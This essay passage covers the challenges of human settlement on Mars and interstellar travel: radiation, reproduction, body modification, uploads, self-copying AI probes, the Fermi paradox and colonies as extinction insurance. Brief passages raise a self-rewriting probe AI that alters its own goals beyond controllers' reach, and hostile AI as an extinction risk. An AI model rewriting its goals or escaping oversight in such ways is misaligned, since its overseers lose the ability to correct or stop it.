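Radiation would be a larger problem for settlers, but easier to manage. Someone living on the open surface would reach the career exposure limit in 2.6 years. Ordinary spacecraft walls halve the dose from solar storms but reduce the dose from cosmic rays by only about 7 per cent. A few metres of soil overhead would stop most of both, so settlers could protect themselves by living underground and limiting their time outside.

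### Low gravity, pregnancy and growth

Gravity on Mars is 38 per cent of Earth's, and on the Moon it is 17 per cent. Nobody has lived in either for much more than three days, so most of the evidence of how low gravity affects the body comes from weightlessness. *A Resistive Soft Robotic Exosuit for Dynamic Body Loading in Hypogravity* reports that astronauts lose 1 to 2 per cent of their bone mass a month in flight, mainly from the legs and hips, and describes a suit that would make the wearer's muscles and bones work harder.

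In *0.33g mitigates muscle atrophy while 0.67g preserves muscle function*, Tsuji, Fujita and colleagues (2026) spun mice in a centrifuge on the space station for four weeks to imitate different levels of gravity. At a third of Earth's gravity, slightly less than on Mars, a calf muscle kept part of the bulk it would have lost in weightlessness. But the mice's forelimb grip weakened, and some of the calf muscle's fibres changed to a type that tires sooner. At two-thirds of Earth's gravity, the mice avoided both changes. Each group had only five or six animals, but the result suggests that people on Mars could not rely on its gravity to keep them fit.

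Mark Shelhamer is more pessimistic about the journey as a whole. In The Planetary Society's *Are we ready to send humans to Mars?*, he writes that a crew sent today would probably survive a three-year trip but almost certainly could not carry out a vigorous exploration programme. If he is right, estimates that assume Apollo's pace of work greatly overstate what a crew could do on Mars.

A settlement needs children, although visitors can put off having them. No woman has yet been pregnant in space. In *Spaceborne and spaceborn*, Holden (2025) divides pregnancy into seven steps between fertilisation and birth and multiplies their chances of success. On Earth, about 30 per cent of fertilised eggs lead to a live birth, and most losses happen before the woman knows she is pregnant. If each step became 5 per cent less likely to succeed in space, the proportion would fall to about 21 per cent. Holden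 thinks that a healthy birth would be possible but less likely, with cosmic rays as the main hazard, and that damage to a baby's brain might not show for years.

Results from animals conflict. One mouse spent two weeks on China's space station, conceived after her return and had borne three healthy litters by March 2026, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's "space mouse" Births Third Healthy Litter* (2026). In September the Russian site iXBT.com reported a study of female mice that had spent six weeks on the International Space Station. Their pups were healthy, but the daughters among them had much smaller litters, and the flown mice's granddaughters had fewer eggs in reserve. Nobody yet knows why, and Live Science's *Spaceflight may harm the reproductive system of astronauts' kids and grandkids* describes the mouse research as early.

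*A systematic review of microgravity on reproductive systems* (Lung, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found many reports of damage to sperm, eggs and early embryos, but the effects varied with cell type, length of exposure and whether the weightlessness was real or simulated. Chinese scientists grew mouse embryos in orbit and recovered them in May 2026, but most of the analysis was still to come, according to Xinhua's *Mouse embryo experiment on China's space station sheds light on life development* (2026).

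None of this work shows what would happen to a child who grew up in Martian gravity. Such a child might be healthy on Mars but have bones and a heart too weak for a visit to Earth.

### Drugs and devices

Clynes and Kline compared an astronaut in a spacecraft to a fish that brings a little water with it to live on land. They wanted to adapt the astronaut's body to space instead. They started with a capsule that sat under the skin and released a drug slowly, as little as a hundredth of a millilitre a day for 200 days. They proposed connecting it to a sensor. If blood pressure moved away from its target, for example, the capsule would release a drug to bring it back without the astronaut noticing. Another sensor would detect radiation and trigger a protective drug.

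The first idea now works well on Earth. Many people with diabetes wear a pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts their insulin, and American regulators approved the first such system in 2016. Drugs that protect against radiation are less advanced. Doctors give one called amifostine to some cancer patients shortly before radiotherapy, but it often causes nausea and low blood pressure, so it is poorly suited to continuous exposure to cosmic rays.

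Clynes and Kline's boldest suggestion was to replace the lungs with a device in the body that would split carbon dioxide into carbon and oxygen and return the oxygen to the blood. The body would still use as much oxygen. A person breathes out about 1.08 kilograms of carbon dioxide a day, and splitting that much would take at least 112 watts of continuous power, even with perfect efficiency. That is about the full output of the Perseverance rover's generator, which weighs about 45 kilograms. A habitat's machinery can do the same job for everyone, and a technician can repair it without surgery.

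They also proposed cooling astronauts on long flights so that they would need fewer supplies. Doctors already cool some patients to about 33 °C for about a day after cardiac arrest. If cooling halved what four people ate during 360 days of travel, it would save about 1.7 tonnes of food, but it would require medical equipment and a person or machine to monitor the sleeping crew. Choosing small astronauts is a simpler way to save supplies. Without recycling, a crew of very large people would need nearly twice as much water as very small people would.

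Cooling was also meant to let people go without pressure suits. Clynes and Kline wrote that blood begins to boil at normal body temperature when the pressure falls below 60 millimetres of mercury (the modern figure is 47), and that a colder body could tolerate lower pressures. But at Martian surface pressure, water boils at around 0 °C, so an astronaut cold enough to avoid boiling would be close to freezing solid.

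### Edited genes

Changing travellers' genes might reduce the harm from radiation. Tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long, survive doses many times higher than those that would kill a person, partly because a protein called Dsup protects their DNA. In 2016 Takekazu Kunieda's team in Tokyo put the gene for Dsup into human cells in a dish, and X-rays then did about 40 per cent less damage to the cells' DNA. If that held for a whole person, a dose of 982 millisieverts would do about as much harm as 590 would otherwise, which is just within NASA's limit.

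Dsup's protection against X-rays may well not extend to cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei that leave a denser track of damage through a cell. Nobody knows what Dsup would do to a human brain over decades. In 2025 American researchers protected mice by injecting RNA that made some of their cells produce the protein for a few hours. A temporary treatment like this might be useful during a solar storm.

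Muscle looks like an easier target. Myostatin is a protein that limits muscle growth. In 2019 Se-Jin Lee and colleagues sent mice without the myostatin gene to the space station. The mice had about twice the normal amount of muscle and kept it for 33 days in orbit.

Doctors can already edit genes in patients. British and American regulators approved an edited-cell treatment for sickle-cell disease in 2023, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with an edit designed for his own mutation. These treatments change blood or liver cells. An edit for radiation resistance would need to reach almost every organ, which is much easier in an embryo because every later cell inherits the change.

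Balistreri and Szocik (2026) therefore argue in *Technologized Reproduction in Space* that settlers should reproduce only with technology. Settlers would use eggs and sperm collected on Earth, select or edit the embryos, and eventually grow them in artificial wombs. This would also spare women the dangers of pregnancy far from a hospital. The nearest thing to an artificial womb is a fluid-filled bag in which doctors in Philadelphia kept premature lambs alive for up to four weeks in 2017. Those lambs had already spent most of their gestation inside a ewe, so the work was a long way from growing a baby from an embryo.

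Even successful gene editing would leave most of the body's needs unchanged, because no known gene would let human tissue work without oxygen or pressure.

### Implants and brains without bodies

Brain implants have improved quickly, but they remove none of the needs in the table. The American company Neuralink had implanted its 1,024-electrode device in 12 people by September 2025. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man who could barely speak had used a 256-electrode implant to produce sentences through a computer, with about 97 per cent of the words correct. The human brain has some 86 billion neurons, so these devices record from only a tiny fraction of them.

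An astronaut with an implant might control a robot from inside a shelter and so spend less time exposed to radiation. A joystick would give much of the same control and be easier to replace. In Neuralink's first patient, most of the fine electrode threads slipped out of place within weeks. The company recovered much of the lost performance with new software, but a second operation on Mars would require a neurosurgeon there.

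Altering the human body would greatly reduce the supplies a crew needs only if most of the body were replaced. A human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses roughly 100 grams of oxygen and a little more than 100 grams of glucose a day. Four brains in machine bodies would need about 0.4 tonnes of glucose over 900 days, compared with 8.6 tonnes of packaged food for four whole people.

The brains would still need warmth, pressure and a constant supply of oxygen. Machines would have to do the work of the lungs, heart, liver, kidneys and immune system, and a failure in the blood supply could kill within minutes. Some of the shielding would be easier, because a brain takes up little room. NASA recommends 10 centimetres of water as extra protection against a once-in-a-century solar storm, and that much water around a ball 20 centimetres across weighs 29 kilograms. But two metres of water, which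 would stop many of the cosmic rays, would weigh 39 tonnes for each brain.

Nobody is close to building such a system. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's team at Yale pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. Some cell functions returned during the six-hour experiment, but the brains showed no sign of awareness. In 2023 researchers in Dallas used a pump to control the blood supply to a living pig's brain separately from the rest of its body. They kept the brain working for five hours, whereas a 900-day mission would last about 4,300 times as long.

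### Uploads

An upload, or whole-brain emulation, is a working copy of a particular human mind run on a computer. To make one, researchers would have to preserve and scan a brain, trace its wiring, work out how each cell and connection behaves, and run the result. An upload would need no food, air or water.

| Traveller | Food, water and oxygen for four over 900 days | What it would still need |
|---|---|---|
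| Unaltered, with recycling | 9.0 tonnes | A complete habitat |
| With implants or edited genes | 9.0 tonnes | A complete habitat, perhaps with less shielding |
| Cooled while travelling | 7.3 tonnes | A complete habitat and medical equipment |
| Living brain in a machine body | about 0.4 tonnes | Oxygen, pressure, warmth, shielding and artificial organs |
| Upload | none | Electricity, cooling and computer chips |

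Nearly all the savings are in the last two rows, so a space agency could spend decades improving hybrids and still have to launch almost the same habitat.

The electricity needed to run an uploaded mind could also cancel the savings from uploading. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a human brain on a computer might take about 10^18 operations a second to reproduce only the firing of neurons, and 10^22 to follow their electrical activity in detail. An AI chip that draws 700 watts can do roughly 10^15. The lower estimate implies 1,000 chips and 700 kilowatts for one upload, 11 times the power of the starter factory that Metzger and colleagues designed for the Moon. The higher one implies 7 gigawatts, the output of several large power stations. A living brain runs on about 20 watts, far less than current chips would need under either estimate.

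Progress on emulating small animals has been real but uneven. Researchers published the wiring of a worm's 302 neurons in 1986, but no emulation yet reproduces everything the worm does. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple model that correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding, and others have attached models based on the fly's wiring to simulated bodies. In 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, producing 1.6 petabytes of data. At that rate, mapping a human brain would produce about two million petabytes.

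The largest whole brain mapped doubled in size about every 4.3 years between the worm and the fly. A human brain is another 19 doublings away, which at that rate would take until early in the next century. The trend is very rough because it rests on only two points. AI has already made it much faster to trace neurons in images, so a human map might come decades sooner.

A map of a human brain would still not be an upload. An upload of a particular person would need that person's memories, which probably depend on the strength and chemistry of the connections between neurons as well as on which neurons are connected. The fly models behave somewhat like a fly, but nobody has shown that any of them retains what the original fly had learned.

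### Who would be altered first

Rees welcomes the prospect that settlers on Mars, who would be ill-adapted to the planet and out of regulators' reach, will redesign themselves. He hopes for heavy regulation on Earth and would not want such rapid change here. But he thinks we should wish the settlers luck in altering their children, who would begin to diverge into a new species. He calls this "secular intelligent design", and it would be much faster than natural selection.

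Rees is right about the motive, but a small Martian base is an unlikely place for human modification to start. Embryo editing needs a fertility clinic, a genetics laboratory and specialists, while the base would have few people and little spare equipment. The settlers would also be less free of regulators than he suggests. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for supervising their citizens' private activities in space, and a colony that imports its medicines and computer chips would have to heed its suppliers. It seems more likely that clinics on Earth would alter the first settlers before they left, perhaps in a country with permissive laws.

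A small population would also struggle to tell whether an edit was safe. If an edit seriously harmed one child in 50, a settlement that had raised 50 edited children would have a 36 per cent chance of having seen no serious harm. Parents might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that the edit was harmless.

### Consent and children

Adults can agree to an implant, but an astronaut whose career depends on accepting one is not entirely free to refuse. Some of the devices Clynes and Kline proposed could be used without consent. They worried that an astronaut who became psychotic might reject treatment, so they wanted a crewmate or a controller on Earth to be able to release the drug remotely. That may be defensible in an emergency, but it gives an employer control over a device inside an employee's body.

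An implant also leaves its owner dependent on the company that made it. More than 350 people had received artificial retinas from the American firm Second Sight when it stopped supporting them and nearly went out of business. When their implants failed, some of those people lost the sight the devices had given them. A settler whose heart or lungs relied on an implant would likewise depend on its manufacturer staying in business.

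Children cannot consent to having their genes edited, to being born on Mars, or to anything else their parents decide before their birth, so an objection based on lack of consent alone would count against all of these decisions. A better objection is that some edits would take away some of the child's choices. Balistreri and Szocik acknowledge that adapting people genetically to life beyond Earth could prevent them from returning. An edit that protected a child's DNA and left the child able to live on Earth would be much easier to defend than one that suited the body only to Mars.

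Defenders of embryo selection can argue that a child from a different embryo would have been somebody else, so the child who exists has lost nothing. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. The argument does not apply to editing, because the same embryo could have developed without the change. It also does not show that parents do nothing wrong when they choose a hard life for a child and could have had a different child with an easier life.

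### The same person or a copy

Suppose a scanner records a woman's brain without harming her, and a computer on Mars runs the upload. The upload remembers her childhood and answers to her name, but the woman is still on Earth, and the two begin to have different experiences. They cannot both be the person who walked into the scanner, because then they would be the same person as each other. Philosophers have answered this puzzle in several ways. Most of their answers assume that the upload has experiences, which is itself disputed.

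Eric Olson and others hold that a person is a living animal. On this view, the upload is not the woman, however well it remembers her life, so she has not gone to Mars. The view fits ordinary cases, such as a patient who loses all memory and is still the same person. It fits less well with the thought that she would go with her brain if surgeons moved it into another body.

In a rival tradition, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, a person continues where their memories and character do. By that standard, the upload and the woman on Earth both have a good claim to be the original person. Robert Nozick proposed that the person is whichever candidate continues the original most closely, provided there is no tie. The woman on Earth would then be the original person while she lived, but the upload might count as her if the scan had killed her. Many philosophers find it hard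 to accept that the upload's identity could depend on what happened to somebody else on another planet.

In 1984 Parfit described a machine that scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. He concluded that we should care about whether someone will have our memories, intentions and character, connected to us by the right sort of cause, rather than about identity itself. A replica meets that condition, so on his view being destroyed and replaced by one is about as good as ordinary survival, even if there is no answer to whether the traveller is still alive.

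Others think the method of uploading matters. David Chalmers argues that the safest route is gradual, with artificial parts replacing neurons a few at a time while the person stays awake, so that there is no obvious moment at which she dies. But many small changes can add up to a large one, and if somebody kept the discarded neurons and reassembled them, it would again be unclear which one was the original person. A smaller group, including Richard Swinburne, believes that a person's identity depends on a soul or some other fact that no scan could capture, so a perfect copy could still be someone else.

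When Chalmers and David Bourget surveyed philosophers in 2020, 54 per cent leaned towards the view that replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be death, and 27 per cent towards survival. The answer might not matter to a nation or company that wanted someone with a geologist's skills on Mars, but it matters a great deal to a person who wants to see Mars. The detailed wiring maps made so far all come from dead tissue that researchers sliced or milled away as they imaged it. If researchers uploaded volunteers by a similar method and the majority view were right, the volunteers would die on Earth. Their uploads would remember deciding to go and would report that the procedure had worked.

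## Working out who could reach other stars

Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, is 4.24 light years away, roughly 180,000 times the average distance to Mars. Voyager 1, the most distant spacecraft so far, would need about 75,000 years to travel that far. A craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light, or 30,000 kilometres a second, would take 42 years, but no engine today comes near that speed.

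The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed, so at a tenth of light speed each kilogram carries

½ × (3 × 10^7)² = 4.5 × 10^14 joules

Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts civilisation's present power use at 20 trillion watts. At that rate, a one-tonne probe would need about six hours of the world's energy use, and a 100,000-tonne ship about 70 years.

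*Artificial Intelligence Probes for Interstellar Exploration and Colonization* (Hein, 2016) allows about 100 tonnes for each traveller, so a ship of that size might hold 1,000 people. Someone who left at 25 would arrive at 67, so the passengers would have to raise children on the way. A thousand people may be too few. The anthropologist Cameron Smith calculated that a healthy population would need tens of thousands, though other researchers have put the number much lower. Sending 20,000 people would take as much energy as the world uses in 1,400 years.

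Flying more slowly saves a lot of energy but takes much longer. In *World ships* (2020), Hein, Smith and colleagues review designs for huge travelling habitats in which many generations would live and die. The table compares some of these with smaller craft.

| Craft | Mass without propellant | Speed, as a share of light's | Years to Proxima Centauri | World energy use needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
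| Small probe | 1 tonne | 10% | 42 | 6 hours |
| Ship for 1,000 people | 100,000 tonnes | 10% | 42 | 70 years |
| Ring-shaped habitats for 100,000 people | 10 million tonnes | 1% | 424 | 70 years |
| "Wet world" ship for 250,000 people, with an artificial sea | 2.2 trillion tonnes | 0.5% | 848 | 3.9 million years |

These are minimum figures. Engines waste energy, and a craft may also have to brake at its destination. A rocket must carry its braking propellant, and it needs more propellant to get that up to speed. If the exhaust left the engine at a twentieth of light speed, a rocket would need a starting mass of about 7 tonnes for every tonne it brought to a tenth of light speed, or about 55 tonnes if it also had to stop. A laser in the solar system could instead push a craft by its sail, and a magnetic field around the craft could slow it by dragging on the thin gas between the stars. But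 at these speeds, a sail turns only a small part of the laser's energy into motion.

If the world's energy supply grew by 2 per cent a year for 300 years, the amount of energy that would last 70 years at present rates of use would then last about ten weeks. Hein and colleagues expect world ships to be unaffordable until after 2300, and think cheaper ways for people to travel might make them obsolete before anyone builds one. So the energy figures make it very likely that machines will go first, but they do not rule out human starflight forever.

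Machines would also have to keep a crewed ship working. Hein and colleagues estimate that several components would need repair or replacement every second, far too many for people to manage by hand. Anyone who could build such a repair system would have solved one of the hardest problems of sending machines alone.

### What a thinking probe would weigh

Passengers need air, food and heavy shielding for the whole journey. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) estimates that a world ship would need shielding equivalent to three feet of concrete. Hein proposes switching off a probe's main computer during the journey, because the probe would have no starlight for power until it arrived. A smaller computer would still have to steer and deal with faults.

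Near Proxima, a probe would wait eight and a half years for an answer from Earth, so it would have to make nearly all its own decisions. Hein assumes this could take as much computing as simulating a human brain, which he puts at 10^20 operations a second. He takes the performance per kilogram of an existing supercomputer, supposes it will improve 100,000-fold by 2050, and arrives at a computer of 40 tonnes. It might use 100 megawatts, which would require 100 tonnes of solar cells. It would also need 100 tonnes of radiators, because a computer in a vacuum can lose heat only by radiating it. With 20 tonnes for everything else, the probe would weigh 260 tonnes on arrival. Getting it to a tenth of light speed would take as much energy as the world uses in 68 days.

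In 2050, one artificial mind would weigh as much as two or three human travellers, including their share of the ship. Hein expects its weight to fall to that of one traveller by 2060. Even before then, a machine mission would be far lighter, because one mind could explore a star system, while founding a settlement would take more than one person. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) extends the trend to 2090, when the payload might weigh about one kilogram.

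That last figure assumes another six decades of exponential progress, which is optimistic. The assumption about the brain may be too pessimistic. About 100,000 of today's AI chips, drawing 70 megawatts, would match the computing power Hein assumes for a brain, but one running copy of a current AI model needs far fewer. If such a model were good enough to explore alone, the probe could be much lighter than 260 tonnes. Uploads, if anyone ever makes them, could travel on similar hardware.

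Falling weights also give engineers a reason to delay. A probe launched today at a twentieth of light speed would reach Proxima in 85 years. One launched 30 years later at twice the speed would arrive 72 years from now, 13 years before the first. Being overtaken would embarrass a probe's owners, but it would be much worse for people who had spent their lives aboard a ship because their grandparents volunteered.

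Hein and Baxter distinguish four kinds of AI probe by what they would do. An Explorer would carry out a scientific plan that people wrote before launch, and could make spare parts from stored designs. A Philosopher would form its own hypotheses and design ways to test them. A Founder would mine and build on a large scale, perhaps preparing a habitat for people or changing a planet's climate. An Ambassador would deal with any extraterrestrials it met.

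They think most of these jobs need only narrow AI that is very good at particular tasks, but that a Founder would need general abilities. They expect an Explorer to do badly anywhere unlike the places in its training data. They suggest a "Gödel machine" for the Philosopher, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove the change will earn it more reward. Since it could also rewrite its goals, they ask how anyone could be sure it would stay harmless, but they leave the question open. If it became harmful, controllers more than four light years away could do little about it.

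### Probes that copy themselves

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce. A machine that builds whatever its instructions describe can build another like itself, but the new machine has no instructions and so can't do the same. Including the instructions in their own description doesn't help, because that description would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann's solution was to use the instructions twice. One part of the machine, the builder, follows them, while another part, the copier, duplicates them without needing to understand them. Hein and Baxter write this as

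instructions + copier → instructions

instructions + builder → copier + builder

Together the two steps produce a complete new machine. Living cells do something similar when they both read their DNA and copy it.

In 1980 the engineer Robert Freitas applied the idea to interstellar travel. His probe would deliver a 443-tonne seed factory to another star system, where the factory would expand for 500 years and then build more probes, so the people who launched the first probe would pay only for that one. If each hop covered ten light years at a tenth of light speed and each stop lasted 500 years, the probes would advance ten light years every 600 years. They could cross the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, in six million years, less than a thousandth of the galaxy's age.

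Nobody has built anything close to this. The robots that Hein and Baxter describe copy themselves from premade parts that people supply, so their closure is very low. The Harvard planetary scientist Robin Wordsworth, cited in Centauri Dreams, points out that the machines we send into space cannot grow, as even the simplest bacterium can.

The astronomer Michael Hart argued in 1975 that if other civilisations had spread through the galaxy, they would have reached Earth by now. The physicist Frank Tipler extended the argument to self-copying probes in 1980. He reasoned that any civilisation a little more advanced than ours could launch one, and that its copies would soon be everywhere. Because none are here, he concluded that intelligent extraterrestrials do not exist.

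### Whether most intelligence is artificial

Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, starts from the same long timescales and reaches a different conclusion. He proposes that we may live in a "postbiological universe", in which most intelligence has moved beyond flesh and blood. His argument has three premises:

- Other civilisations could be billions of years old. Sun-like stars formed early enough for intelligence to have appeared in our galaxy four or five billion years ago.
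- Technological civilisations can last far longer than the century or so that ours has had radio.
- Culture changes much faster than biology, so within thousands of years a civilisation would probably make minds better than its own.

Dick admits that his argument is not a rigorous deduction. It assumes that other civilisations exist, that they keep improving their machines instead of banning them or losing interest, and that artificial minds come to outnumber or outlast their makers. The only example we have is our own species, which has not finished the process. His second premise makes Tipler's question harder to answer, because civilisations that last for millions of years have plenty of time to reach us.

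De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, tried to quantify the idea. He used the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations we might detect by multiplying factors such as the rate of star formation, the share of planets with life and how long a civilisation lasts. Most of these values are unknown, so he drew them at random from wide ranges 100,000 times. In his main case, the Milky Way was artificial in 48 per cent of the runs, biological in 16 per cent and empty of both in 36 per cent.

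Those percentages depend heavily on how De Visscher counted. He scored a run as artificial if it produced both kinds of intelligence, because he expects machines to spread faster. When he let biological civilisations last as long as artificial ones, the median number of biological civilisations rose to 68, about 100 times the artificial figure, yet 48 per cent of the runs still counted as artificial and only 29 per cent as biological. He also assumed that life is not extremely rare. Without that assumption, about 95 per cent of the simulated galaxies were empty. The simulation helps show what the postbiological argument implies, but it is weak evidence that the argument is right.

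### The missing probes

Hart and Tipler's argument becomes much stronger when it includes other galaxies. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, models probes, or anything else that spreads and leaves no room for observers like us, with three quantities: how often a galaxy launches them, how fast they travel and when the first could have started. The share of galaxies they have filled by now is

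share filled = 1 − e^(−kλ)

where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the speed and the starting time. At a tenth of light speed, they would have filled half the universe if only one galaxy in a million had ever launched them. Ten times as many launches would fill 99.9 per cent of it. For probes travelling at almost the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough to fill half, because ten times the speed covers a thousand times the volume.

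Our galaxy shows no sign of this, so either probes that copy themselves without limit must be extraordinarily rare, or we live in a region they haven't filled. Kipping acknowledges that the second possibility is hard to rule out. If nobody can evolve in a filled region, every observer will be in an unfilled one, however few remain. But light travels ten times as fast as his slower probes, so if they changed a galaxy noticeably, astronomers could see the change long before the probes arrived.

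Other replies to Tipler concern motives. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that sensible civilisations would not build such dangerous machines, and that some might build other machines to hunt them down. The astronomer Duncan Forgan later found in simulations that hunters would usually make little difference to the number of probes. The appeal to good sense would work only if every civilisation showed it, since a single exception could fill the galaxy with probes. De Visscher tries to avoid this problem by supposing that artificial minds merge whenever they meet, leaving no rebels, and that the merged mind has no interest in us. This is possible, but he gives little reason to expect rival machines to merge instead of fighting or keeping apart.

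Quieter probes are harder to rule out. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, imagines ten-kilogram probes that travel at a hundredth of light speed and copy themselves only two or three times each. Accelerating one to that speed would take about as much energy as the world uses in two seconds. Ivliev still expects a civilisation millions of years old to have left some near the Sun, and takes their absence as a sign that no such civilisation arose within reach. That conclusion is too strong because, as Ellery notes, our exploration of the solar system has been cursory, and old mine workings on an asteroid would be hard to tell from natural features. He suggests searching the Moon for unusual ratios of thorium to other elements, which an ancient nuclear reactor might have left.

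The lack of any sign of alien technology is therefore strong evidence against a universe full of machines that use everything they reach, but hardly any evidence against a few machines that are hard to detect. It doesn't support the idea that self-copying probes are easy to make, because they may be too difficult for anyone to build, or there may be nobody else to build them.

### Machines first, people later

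Sending machines to the stars need not rule out human settlement, and could make it easier. Hein and Baxter describe one of Baxter's stories, in which a probe to Alpha Centauri, the star system that includes Proxima, builds a station that can slow later ships with a beam. Those ships would not need to carry propellant for braking, which would cut the starting mass of the rocket described above from 55 tonnes to 7 for every tonne delivered. A Founder probe might also have a habitat running before anyone set out.

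A bolder plan is to send people as embryos. The probe would build a habitat, grow frozen embryos in artificial wombs and raise the children. Freezing may be the easiest part. In 2025 an Ohio couple had a baby from an embryo that had been stored for more than 30 years, and the flight would take 42. Radiation is a bigger worry, because frozen cells cannot repair themselves. At the rate Curiosity measured on its way to Mars, the total dose would be about 28 sieverts, several times what would kill an adult if received all at once. But embryos are tiny, so the 39 tonnes of water needed to shield a single living brain could shield thousands of them. Bringing the water up to speed would take another ten days of the world's energy use. Hein and Baxter also discuss sending the genetic code by radio and printing the DNA on arrival, which would avoid the radiation but need far more advanced machinery.

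Even if artificial wombs worked, the children would need the microbes that babies normally pick up from their mothers and other people. Raising them could be harder still. Supporters of the plan have suggested humanoid robots as foster parents, which Hein and Baxter call perhaps optimistic. Deaf children in Nicaragua invented a sign language in the 1970s, so children can create some culture without being taught it, but they had adults to look after them. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall predicts that a group with no adults at all would develop abnormally and die out. Engineers could test a Founder's mining and building in the solar system, but they could not ethically test its parenting, because that would mean leaving babies with machines and no adults.

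A mission could avoid that problem by sending some adults with the embryos. Sending 100 people, at 100 tonnes each, would take about seven years of the world's energy, compared with 1,400 years for Smith's 20,000 people. The embryos would supply the genetic variety that such a small crew would lack, and the children would have human parents.

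## Weighing settlement as insurance against extinction

A second home for humanity, on Mars or near another star, would matter most if everyone on Earth died. In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) sets out the argument for building one. A catastrophe can wipe out humanity only if it reaches every group of people. That is much less likely if the groups are independent, so that a disaster for one need not be a disaster for the rest. Settling space would make some groups independent, and so make extinction much less likely.

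How independent they would be varies from one catastrophe to another. To test the argument, we can therefore take each kind of catastrophe separately, multiply two chances and add up the results:

protection = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

where p is the chance that a catastrophe kills everyone on Earth and s is the chance that the settlement outlives it. Outliving it means carrying on indefinitely without Earth, not lasting a few months longer. Each p should include only the cases in which that catastrophe is the one that finishes life on Earth, so that no extinction counts twice.

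Suppose, for illustration, that without a space colony humanity would face a 1 per cent risk of extinction from one threat and a 5 per cent risk from hostile AI. If a colony would survive the first threat half the time and hostile AI one time in twenty, it would reduce these risks by 0.5 and 0.25 percentage points, lowering the total from 6 per cent to 5.25 per cent. AI is five times as dangerous as the other threat in this example but provides half as much reason to build the colony. Safety work that cut the risk from AI from 5 per cent to 4 per cent would lower the total by more than the colony would, and it would also protect the people on Earth.

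### Which dangers a colony might outlive

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 6 chance that within a century humanity will go extinct or permanently lose its potential, which he calls an existential catastrophe. The table uses four of his estimates, but the survival chances are invented and apply to a colony that no longer needs Earth.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the century | Chance the colony outlives it (illustrative) | Protection |
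|---|---|---|---|
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 90% | 0.009 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 80% | 0.08 points |
| Engineered pandemic | 3.3% | 60% | 2 points |
| Hostile AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |

Ord's figures are one careful person's judgement, and they somewhat overstate the danger of extinction because they include disasters short of it. Still, the figures would have to be very different for asteroids and volcanoes to be a good reason to settle Mars soon. Gottlieb cites a less reassuring estimate, that humanity would last another 87,000 years on average if it faced only natural threats. That is a risk of about 0.11 per cent a century, so even a colony that survived every natural disaster could not reduce the risk of extinction by more than that.

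Pandemics are the strongest argument for a colony, because the months-long flight to Mars would act as a quarantine. A germ designed to kill everybody might have a long incubation period, but it would still have to get aboard a ship before anyone noticed the outbreak. A sealed refuge on Earth could offer some of the same protection for much less money.

Gottlieb considers the objection that a colony, even if it works, may be a poor use of a fixed budget for reducing such risks. He replies that reusable rockets have made launches far cheaper, and that money for settlement would probably not come out of the budget for preventing pandemics. He also adopts Ord's suggestion that space is inspiring enough to increase the total budget. The point about separate budgets resembles Crawford's argument that Apollo's science was good value because somebody else had paid for the flights. It is a reason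 not to oppose a colony funded by a billionaire, but a government choosing between a colony and better vaccines would still have to compare them.

### A colony that still needs Earth

For a colony that depends on supplies from Earth, s is close to zero in every row of the table. Becker, in *Tech oligarchs are gambling our future on a fantasy*, points out that residents of Elon Musk's planned Mars colony would depend on his company SpaceX for everything, including air. If the deliveries stopped, they would live until something essential broke and they had no spare. Stockpiles would only postpone this. A colony that needed 10 tonnes of parts a year and had stored 200 tonnes could last 20 years, if it had guessed correctly which parts would fail.

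The exception is a catastrophe that kills people but leaves Earth habitable. Colonists who outlived a pandemic could return to Earth once the germ had died out, provided they had a working ship, fuel and enough people to start again. They would need to survive alone for only a few years, which is far easier than doing so indefinitely.

A colony would take a long time to become fully independent. Gottlieb cites a 2019 study suggesting that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to build. A colony started now would therefore protect nobody until about the end of the period that Ord's estimates cover. Its value as insurance would depend on how dangerous later centuries turned out to be.

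AI-controlled robots that could mine, repair and manufacture without help might make a colony independent decades sooner, which would raise its chance of surviving wars and pandemics. But the same abilities would make a hostile AI more dangerous. In the invented example, the colony's benefit would disappear if the AI that made it independent also raised the risk from hostile AI from 5 per cent to about 5.8 per cent. The colony would not be responsible for all of that increase, since companies are developing capable AI for other reasons and would continue even if nobody wanted to live on Mars.

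### Whether AI would follow people to Mars

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raised this problem with Musk at SpaceX's rocket factory in 2012. Musk explained that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. Isaacson (2023) gives the best account of the conversation, in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, because he quotes Hassabis and also interviewed Musk at length.

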